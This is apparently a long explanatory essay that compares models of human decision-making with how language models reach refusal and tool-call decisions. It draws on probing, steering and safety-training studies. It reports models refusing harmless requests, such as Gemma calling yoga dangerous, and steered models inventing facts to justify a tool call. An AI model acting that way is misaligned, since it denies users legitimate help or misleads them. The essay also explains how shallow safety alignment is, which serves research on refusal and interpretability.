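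A deadline has a similar effect. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that the best bounds move towards each other over time when a deadline may cut the decision short. The viewer may not know when the deadline will come, but must know its probability distribution. The proof also assumes that missing the deadline is at least half as bad as a wrong answer, so that missing it is never better than guessing, and that the risk of the deadline arriving in the next moment does not fall as time passes. Waiting uses up time and brings the deadline closer, and the closer deadline makes each further delay less attractive than the last. If the deadline is certain to arrive eventually, the two bounds meet, and from then on the viewer should answer however weak the evidence is.

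Frazier and Yu simulated a viewer who had to decide whether a coin came up heads 45% or 55% of the time. With a fixed deadline of 40 flips, the bounds narrowed smoothly and met at the last opportunity to respond. A cap on a reasoning model's chain of thought creates a comparable problem, and keeping the bound fixed until the cap would be wasteful.

Falling bounds can't correct every error. In Ratcliff's extended model, the drift varies from trial to trial around a mean m with standard deviation s, and if it varies enough, it sometimes points toward the wrong answer. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, this happens on 2.3% of trials. On those trials, waiting makes the viewer more likely to be wrong, so no bound, however high, can get the error rate below 2.3%.

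### Do people lower their bounds?

Some of the evidence suggests that they do. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, used the choices and response times of two monkeys and six people to work out the cost each assigned to another moment of watching. The implied cost rose as the decision went on, which is a further reason for the bound to fall. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, tested the idea more directly by changing the cost of time during the task, and concluded that people take this cost into account.

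Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports a signal that changes with time, doesn't depend on the dots and adds to the neurons' response to the evidence. If the firing rate that triggers an answer stays the same, this extra activity reduces the evidence needed to reach it. Researchers call this an urgency signal, and it is mathematically equivalent to a falling bound. In the theory of Drugowitsch and colleagues, urgency should not depend on how hard the current trial is, because the viewer doesn't know that at the start. They report that the recordings match this prediction.

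When bounds fall, late decisions rest on less evidence, so errors tend to be slow. But errors are also slow under a fixed bound if the drift varies between trials, because most errors then occur on trials with weak drift, which take longer. Slow errors alone therefore don't show that someone has lowered a bound. Variation in the starting point makes errors fast instead. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* finds that the basic model fits neither humans nor rats and considers these kinds of variability as the explanation.

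The shape of the bound's fall is also uncertain. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* assumes that the bound stays constant for a while and then drops with the square of the time since the drop began. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* describes the overall shape as still unclear, partly because these models need many trials to fit. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* notes that the result mainly describes an average rule, whereas a person may change rules from one trial to the next.

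Researchers also disagree about whether people accumulate evidence over long periods. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* reviews a rival proposal by Cisek and colleagues, called urgency gating, in which the viewer smooths the evidence over a short recent window and multiplies it by the time elapsed. Old evidence fades quickly, and the viewer eventually answers because the multiplier keeps growing. Their model explained behaviour in a task where the evidence changed partway through, and the bounded models they tested did not. People and monkeys probably demand less evidence as time passes, at least in some tasks, but the experiments haven't settled how they do it.

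### Ignoring late evidence

Viewers may stop accumulating evidence before they respond. Kiani and colleagues tested this with two monkeys that couldn't control how long the dots stayed on. Each display lasted between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds, with durations chosen so that the monkeys couldn't anticipate the end, and the monkeys had to wait for a signal before moving their eyes. If they had used all the evidence, the weakest motion they could reliably judge should have kept falling in inverse proportion to the square root of viewing time. It did so for about 420 milliseconds, after which longer viewing helped much less.

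One possible explanation was a leaky accumulator, which gradually loses old evidence, so the last part of the display should matter most. The other was a bounded accumulator, which stops when it has enough evidence, so the first part should matter most. To test these explanations, Kiani and colleagues looked at 1,811 trials with 0% coherence that lasted more than 700 milliseconds. The dots had no overall direction, but random fluctuations briefly favoured one side or the other. Early fluctuations predicted the monkeys' choices, and late ones had little effect.

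They then ran 18,017 trials with one of the monkeys, adding a 200-millisecond pulse of slightly stronger or weaker motion to each. Across all trials, the pulse shifted choices as much as a constant 1.3% coherence would have. But on displays longer than 700 milliseconds, pulses that began after about 360 milliseconds had no detectable effect. Pulses stayed effective for longer when the motion was weak. A bound would explain this, because weak evidence takes longer to reach it, but a fixed time limit wouldn't.

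The monkeys had evidently decided while the dots were still moving, but their behaviour didn't show it until the signal came. *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation* studies this moment in people. Five participants watched dots for a time set by the experimenter, then moved a clock hand to where it had been when they felt they had decided. The paper proposes that people become aware of a decision when the evidence crosses the bound.

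Late evidence can also lose its influence without an explicit bound. Bogacz and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which x reinforces itself:

dx = (λx + A) dt + c dW, with λ > 0.

Once x is well to one side, its own value drives it further that way, and later evidence can rarely bring it back. With A = c = λ = 1, errors never fall below 7.9%, however high the bound. Kiani and colleagues allow that a mechanism like this could also end a decision. It may describe a chain of thought better than a simple bound does, because an early mistake can gain influence as the text continues.

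### Changing course after the hand has moved

People can reverse a decision after they have begun to act on it. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) had three people move a robotic handle to a left or right target according to the direction of the dots. Each did at least 500 practice trials and then 1,500 test trials. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it set off towards one and curved round to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

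They had seen no dots after setting off, so the new evidence must have come from what they saw just before. The brain takes time to process the dots and start a movement, and Resulaj and colleagues estimated the combined delay at 300 to 400 milliseconds. Evidence shown during that delay comes too late to affect the first choice but can still overturn it. On trials with a change of mind, random fluctuations near the end of the display tended to favour the final choice over the initial one, which supported this account.

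Processing all the leftover evidence and then choosing whichever side was ahead would be the most accurate policy, but it predicted more changes of mind than people made and put them all at the end, when some came early in the movement. In a better-fitting model, x continued from the first bound until it reached a separate change-of-mind bound or time ran out. For all three people, this new bound was on the other side of zero, so the remaining evidence had to shift the total in favor of the other choice, not just weaken the case for the original one.

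This explains why corrections were most common at intermediate coherence. Initial errors are rare when the motion is very strong, and very weak motion seldom supplies enough evidence to cross the second bound in the time left.

These results can be reconciled with those from Kiani's monkeys, which ignored late evidence. The monkeys answered with eye movements, which are too fast to redirect once they start, so they had less to gain from reconsidering than people moving a hand, which can change direction on the way. Even with hand movements, the effort of reversing matters. In *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014) found that people changed their minds less often when the targets were further apart. The best explanation was that people demanded more evidence before reversing and spent less time considering a reversal.

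*Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) found that people doing a motion task sometimes changed their minds even when no further evidence was available after the first decision, mostly on trials where the first response had been slow. Resulaj and colleagues' account doesn't cover these cases because it depends on evidence still being processed. These cases are closer to the situation of a reasoning model, which has the whole request before it starts to think.

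## Whether reasoning accumulates evidence in letter counting, quiz questions and tool calls

A chain of thought is hard to treat as a sequential test mainly because the request doesn't change while the model thinks. The model generates the chain from the request, its own weights and some random draws. The weights and draws don't depend on who is asking, so once the request is fixed, any given chain is equally probable whether the person is a suspicious partner or a forgetful owner. The log-likelihood ratio of every sentence is therefore zero, and Wald's running total never changes.

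That argument applies only to a reader who has already worked out everything the request implies, and neither language models nor people have done that. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes gets no new information about where the pieces are, but may find a checkmate they didn't see at first. Similarly, a model may need to write out that the phone's owner is asleep before it can use the fact that the owner hasn't agreed to anything. A sentence in a chain of thought can therefore be evidence in a weaker sense, by letting the model use information that was already in the request.

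### How much 20 sentences are worth

Even if every sentence brings out something useful, the model writes each one after reading the ones before it, so their errors are related. Suppose each of n sentences gives a noisy estimate of how harmful the request is, with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sentences that the chain is worth:

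m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 20 sentences and a correlation of 0.3, m is 20/6.7, or about 3. Writing more sentences barely helps, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

A model that added up these sentences as if they were independent would be badly overconfident. For normally distributed evidence, the correct total is the naive total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 20 sentences, a naive total of 4.55 (the upper bound in the earlier refusal example) shrinks to 0.68, so the evidence favours harm by about 2 to 1 rather than 95 to 1.

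The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the pattern of correlation matters as much as its size. Equal correlation between all pairs of sentences fits an error that they all share. If every sentence relies on an initial assumption that the phone belongs to the user, adding more sentences will not average out an error in that assumption. If each sentence instead depends mainly on the one before, so that the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.09 to 0.027 as sentences get further apart, 20 sentences are worth about 11 independent ones, and further sentences keep adding evidence. Real chains probably contain both kinds of dependence. A model has some chance of escaping a shared error if it rereads the request, but not if it only elaborates on its first interpretation.

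### Recounting letters

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested whether models go back to their input, using a task with a known ideal running total. A model receives letters one at a time, each in its own conversational turn, and must say which of two target letters appeared more often. The standard version has 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. The experimenters fill in "wait" as the model's response after every letter except the last, so the model always sees the whole sequence. It then answers either immediately or after thinking, with the same history in both cases. The ideal method is to add 1 for one target and subtract 1 for the other, which gives Wald's running total up to a constant factor.

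To measure how much each letter influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted the model's final preference, y, to the sequence:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀.

Here xᵢ is +1 if the letter at position i is one target, −1 if it is the other and 0 if it is neither. A perfect counter gives every position the same weight.

When the models answered directly, they put most weight on the last few letters, a little extra on the first and very little on the middle, averaged over seven models. The monkeys in Kiani's experiment had the opposite bias and neglected late evidence. Judged by the probability they gave to the correct letter, the models' direct answers were worse than a coin flip in every condition except the two with the most lopsided sequences. When the models thought first, their answers improved at every length and level of difficulty, and the weights became nearly uniform.

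The model had the same letters whether it answered directly or reasoned first, so the improvement must have come from how it used them. This is fairly direct evidence that a chain of thought can extract information that the model doesn't use when it answers directly.

It is less certain how the models did this. Xue and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens while computing the next one. Even after thinking, the model's attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones when it gave its final answer. But in the chains they inspected, the model had gone back through the letters, written out counts and sometimes checked them, and the final answer drew on those counts. They conclude that thinking probably builds a count that didn't exist before. They did not check whether the activations already held a running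 count, so thinking might instead help the model use one it had formed while processing the letters.

The length of the reasoning fits Wald's test less well. A sequential test stops earlier when the evidence is clearer, but the reasoning grew markedly with the number of letters and shrank only weakly as the imbalance between the targets increased. The comparison is a little unfair, because an exact count of a sequence split 22 to 18 requires reading nearly all of it. Still, the models seem to have reread the list to the end rather than stopping when a total reached a bound.

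A further experiment suggests that confidence is an unreliable reason to stop. The models played ten games in a single conversation, without thinking, and learned after each game whether their answer was right. Their answers became more confident as the games went on, but the probability they gave to the correct letter fell. The largest of the seven models uses 12 billion parameters per token, and larger models may count better without thinking.

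If models process requests the way they process lists of letters, a model that answers directly might give too little weight to a remark about a sleeping partner in the middle of a long request. Thinking first might correct this, which would be one reason a model refuses correctly after thinking but wrongly complies without it. This is only a guess, because ordinary prose is very different from a list of letters.

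### Easy and hard quiz questions

The letter task fixes the evidence and measures the final answer. Boppana and colleagues tracked how the answer developed as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B worked through the two multiple-choice tests mentioned earlier, the recall quiz (MMLU-Redux) and the science questions (GPQA-Diamond). At each point in the chain, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to its activations, by forcing it to answer, and by asking another language model to infer the answer from the text so far.

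On the recall questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the language model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. On the science questions, all three started much lower and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the rates at which the probe and the language model reading the text improved was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

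In terms of a sequential test, an easy question starts close to a bound or past it, and a hard one starts near the middle. Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Boppana and colleagues repeated the recall test with distilled models, smaller models trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

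One of the recall questions asked what a particular print command produces in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model focused on the version number, which had been in the question from the start, and switched answers. The probe's prediction changed too. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence could have made it give the wrong answer, and the same might happen with a phone request whose most important detail is easy to overlook.

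Boppana and colleagues used such a rule, which in effect puts a bound on the probe's confidence, to get the token savings of 80% and 30% mentioned earlier. The saving depends on the bound. On the recall questions, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the performance and saved 50% of the tokens.

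For this to work, the probe's confidence has to be calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's probe was well calibrated on both tests. The GPT-OSS probe, trained on recall questions, was overconfident on science questions. A refusal probe trained on clearly harmful requests might likewise be overconfident on ambiguous ones, and would then stop the model too soon on the requests that most need thought.

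The results also depend on the type of probe. On the recall test, a linear probe on a single token identified DeepSeek-R1's final answer 31.85% of the time, barely better than the 28.24% from a probe trained on random labels. An attention probe, which takes a learned weighted average over all the tokens so far, reached 87.98%. Information about the answer was present but spread across the text, so using only the single-token probe could have led someone to conclude that the model hadn't yet formed an answer.

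The smooth rise on the science questions is an average over many questions, so it may not reflect evidence accumulating within each chain. The average would also rise smoothly if every chain jumped to its answer in one step, with the jump at a different point in each. Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps that would have this effect, often after moderately confident guesses that the model went on to revise. They measured the jump's position as a fraction of the chain and found that it depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. This could still fit a sequential test, in which hard questions take longer, because a hard question could lengthen the text on both sides of the jump and leave the fraction unchanged.

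### Decisions to act or hold back

Refusing is a decision not to act, so tool calls may be a closer comparison than quiz answers. A model with access to tools, such as a search engine or a weather service, has to decide whether to call one or reply in words. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict that decision in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end.

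They then tried to change the decision by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. They took the average activations before reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, μ₊, and in cases where it didn't, μ₋. The steered activations were

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋),

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes against a call. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

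The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. One user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two language models classified the cases where steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call on one benchmark. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of those the steered response contained invented facts, settings or intentions to support the call.

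This is good evidence that the direction influences the decision, but weaker evidence that the decision was complete before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and throughout its reasoning, so the effect could have come at any point. One benchmark also mixed requests that no available tool could handle with simple requests that a tool could handle, so a probe might do well on it by detecting the kind of request.

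Accurate early prediction doesn't show that the model has already decided, either. The early probe agreed with a probe at the end of the reasoning in just over 80% of cases, so the reasoning could still have changed a good number of decisions. In the drift-diffusion model with no drift, evidence that has moved halfway from the start to the upper bound will reach that bound first 75% of the time. A probe that measured the evidence at that point would predict the outcome well above chance before the decision was made.

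In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to interject or stay silent. This decision became decodable much later. A probe applied before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only the text of the conversation. The probe's AUROC rose well above that level only at the end of the reasoning.

This failure to find an early decision is more convincing than most because the same method did find one in another version of the model. After the model was fine-tuned to give its decision directly, without reasoning, the decision could be decoded at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. Training can therefore change when a decision forms, even when the task and the underlying model stay the same.

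The reasoning model did seem to recognise the situation early. Before it began to reason, a probe could tell which of five reasons for interjecting applied, such as a factual error or an undefined term, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 (chance is 0.20). By the end of its reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 0.335. The model may recognise the kind of case and decide what to do about it in separate steps, as appears to happen with harmfulness and refusal.

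The two studies may disagree partly because their controls differ. In *Why2Speak*, the early signal looked stronger when the data mixed ordinary conversation with scenarios constructed to need an interjection, because a probe could learn to tell the two sources apart. The figures above compare similar conversations, but a modest early signal still remained when the probes ran on complete conversations instead of three-line extracts.

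The tasks also differ. A model can often tell from a list whether a suitable tool exists, but deciding whether to interrupt people takes more judgment. If this difference explains the results, a model might decide early about a flagrantly harmful request, as with a tool call, and late about an ambiguous request involving a locked phone, though neither study tested refusal.

### Reading the next word instead of the decision

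A more basic objection to all of these probes is that they could be detecting the name of an option the model is about to write. A model that weighs several options names them as it goes, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. In the phone example, a model about to write "I could refuse, but most people who ask this have forgotten their own passcode" may appear to have decided to refuse just before it writes the word "refuse".

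Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities with a synthetic reasoning task in which the model chooses among several named candidates. They used chains in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one but later answered correctly. At the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer.

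| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate nearly every time, but they identified the final answer barely more often than chance. The final answer became easy to decode only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy rose from 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 0.393 at four tokens and 0.857 at one.

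A low score might mean only that the probe was too weak. To check this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B from 0.221 to 0.317, so the probe could detect at least that kind of signal. The model might still have represented its answer more faintly or in some other form.

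They also found a clear counterexample to their own result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned through multiple-choice questions from MMLU, probes could decode both the next option and the final answer, but they decoded the final answer much better. At one layer, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 0.628, compared with 0.230 for the next-option probe. The final answer was decodable before the model had referred to any option by letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking what the model would choose rather than which answer was correct.

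The counterexample used the same kind of attention probe as *Reasoning Theater* on a similar quiz, which makes it less likely that the early answers in *Reasoning Theater* were just upcoming words. Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because the model, task, probe and choice of tokens all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and task separately, but some of the probes did not train properly. Reasoning chains about refusal often mention both refusing and helping, so it isn't safe to assume which signal a probe has found.

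### Checks before a reading counts as commitment

Suppose a probe gives a 90% chance of refusal after the third sentence of a reasoning chain about the locked phone. The score could come from the wording of the request, so the probe should clearly beat a classifier given only the text. The two should be compared on similar requests, such as the executor's and the suspicious partner's, because almost any classifier can tell a phone request from a recipe. The researcher should also train a second probe, at the same token, to predict whether the model will next mention refusing or helping. If only the second probe works, the activations at that token predict what the model is about to write, not whether it will eventually refuse.

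A probe that passes these checks has found information about the outcome, but the model may not use it. Changing the activations can help show whether it does, provided the change affects the outcome itself. In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues took the activations from just before a model named one candidate and replaced them with those from just before it named another. The model switched to the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

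A model can also override a leaning that a probe has read correctly. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model chose walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo read its activations with a second language model trained to answer questions about them. In five of the six runs examined that ended in "drive", the reading just before the model committed was "walk". This suggests that the reasoning overturned a default late, but the evidence is thin because the second model recognised "drive" in only three of the six runs even when the answer was already in the text it was reading.

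Forced answering doesn't settle the question either, because cutting off the reasoning can change the decision. Without reasoning, the base model in *Why2Speak* interjected in 98.9% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Stopping the reasoning partway changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so some of the change came from disrupting the reasoning format. The content also had a modest effect, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those the model made with its full reasoning.

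Resampling from the third sentence is the most direct test of commitment. If the model refuses in seven runs out of ten, the probe may be right about which outcome is more likely, but the model has not committed. The researcher needs about 150 continuations, all ending in refusal, to be 95% confident that the model would comply less than 2% of the time from that point.

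## Chat models that decide at the first word

A chat model without a chain of thought processes the request in one pass, and its first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure", usually settles whether it refuses. It writes no reasoning sentences to resample from. In terms of Wald's test, all of its observations come before it writes anything.

This makes refusal easy to measure. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, listed the tokens that usually open each model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply to get P, and took the log-odds:

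refusal metric = ln(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose a model gives refusing openings a total probability of 0.88 when someone asks about a sleeping partner's phone and 0.12 when someone has forgotten their own passcode. The metric, which is the log-odds that the model will refuse, is then about 2 for the first request and −2 for the second. The Bayesian version of Wald's test instead uses the log-odds that the request is harmful. The metric is crude because "I" counts as a refusing opening but can also begin "I can help with that".

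A chat model opens with a verdict because of how developers trained it. It could instead begin "That depends on whose phone it is" and work out the answer in the reply.

### What safety training changed

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

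They then compared each chat model with its base model, the version that exists before safety training. They ran both models over a set of harmful answers and measured how far apart their next-token probabilities, p and q, were at each position. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

If there were only two possible tokens, and the chat model gave one of them a probability of 95% while the base model gave it 5%, D would be 2.65. If those probabilities were 60% and 50%, D would be 0.02. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

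When Qi and colleagues made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The models had learned from ordinary text how such a sentence usually continues. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few words.

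*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why training has this effect. First, people who write example refusals put the refusal at the start. Second, training methods penalise large departures from the base model, which favours a small change at the start. Third, each token depends on the ones before it, so an early change determines most of what follows. Qi and colleagues add that a model that always refuses at the start rarely writes the later text that training could correct.

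Other training can spread the change over more tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the user's intent before it writes a token marking its decision. Training changes that model's probabilities throughout the assessment, with an effect that peaks near the decision token and then fades.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues also looked for refusal in the activations of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. As in the steering experiments on tool calls, they built a direction by subtracting averages, here subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They took these averages at tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and for each model chose the layer and token that gave the most effective direction. Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse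 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three physical benefits of yoga, replying that yoga could be dangerous.

This one direction is enough to produce a refusal, but it is less clear what the direction represents. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and accept nearly all plainly harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

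### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The way to tell these apart is to look at requests that a model gets wrong, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* does for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat software adds template tokens after each request to mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, just before the reply. The model has read the whole instruction by the first of these tokens, so it has the same information at both.

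They first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the model's errors were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to accept were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept them.

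Each position yields its own direction, and in Llama 2 the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Pushing along either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone can't show what a direction represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore uses a test in which the two should have opposite effects. A request such as making a cake was followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and an instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly", and pushing along the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

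This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request. The refusal direction may mainly promote negative or refusing words, since "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it.

A model might therefore detect that reading a sleeping partner's messages is harmful and still begin its reply with "Sure". It might also refuse the owner with the forgotten passcode despite detecting no harm. Better detection wouldn't fix either error, because both occur between assessing harm and choosing the first word. A separate safeguard could use the harmfulness signal directly. On harmful requests disguised by persuasive wording, a classifier built this way from Qwen2's activations was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

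In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the separation in five model families, but only at some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They then fine-tuned models so that harmful requests activated both directions together. The average success rate of four attacks fell by more than three-quarters in both main models, and over-refusal also fell. The fine-tuning also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the coupling may not explain all of the improvement.

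A reasoning model may take longer to get from detecting harm to refusing. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Adding the harmfulness direction during a single pass raised the probability of refusal words for a few layers, but the effect was gone by the output. Adding it at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, but only 4% of benign requests. A chat model that starts its response by accepting or refusing has only the template tokens in which to get from detecting harm to refusing.

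### What a harmfulness probe may have learned

Many probes for harmfulness score almost perfectly on prompts, but those scores may not show that models recognise harm before they reply. Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, with different vocabulary and phrasing, so a probe can succeed by learning those differences.

Maruyama and Pace demonstrated this in a 2026 analysis of OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers released versions saved throughout training. They built directions for seven categories of harm by subtracting average activations, as Arditi and colleagues had. Near initialisation, with weights still close to random, the AUROC was already about 0.9. A network in that state can't understand harm, but a direction can still separate prompts by vocabulary alone, because each token starts with its own random vector and different words therefore produce different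 activations.

They then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. In some categories the early AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near the maximum, so the rewording had evidently left some other cue in place. On a more tightly controlled set, where harmful and harmless prompts shared the same sentence structure, the untrained network scored near chance and its score rose with training. Trained models therefore seem to represent more than vocabulary, but a high AUROC on ordinary test prompts doesn't show that they do.

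That controlled set came from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which had found the same problem in finished models. Its probes scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, but often failed completely on other collections. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 99.4% in the first test but flagged only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in a new set. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, mostly scoring above 95%.

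Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When a language model rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had partly learned the phrasing of harmful prompts. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

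When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. They may well be right, but they asked the models only about the original collections, not the altered prompts, so vocabulary could have helped the models too.

A harmfulness probe should therefore clearly beat the same probe trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model, in addition to beating a text-only classifier on similar requests. The test prompts should come from a new collection and include harmless requests with alarming words and harmful requests in bland language.

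By this standard, the evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately is fairly strong. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, yet their representations at the end of the instruction fell closer to the harmless cluster. The question about harm is stronger evidence because it tests the direction's effect on the model's answers, and there is no obvious reason why a direction that only tracked vocabulary would change them.

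### Training without a refusal statement

If safety training teaches a model to open with a verdict, leaving the verdict out of the training examples might change how the model judges requests. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Refuse without Refusal* by fine-tuning base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They split each safety response into a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They trained separate models on different versions of the responses.

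The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests after each kind of training. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so higher is better. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower is better.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest-Safe | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
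| Rationale, then refusal statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| One-sentence rationale only | 74% | 65% | 2% | 5% |

Removing the refusal statement raised compliance with the harmless requests by 32 points on XSTest-Safe and 19 on OKTest. The last row is a control for length, since a full rationale is much longer than a refusal statement and the extra text could have caused the improvement. A one-sentence rationale, about as long as a refusal statement, did slightly better than the full one and far better than the statement alone. Removing the statement also raised Llama-3.1-70B's compliance from 50% to 75% on XSTest-Safe and from 53% to 68% on OKTest, with no increase in compliance with harmful requests.

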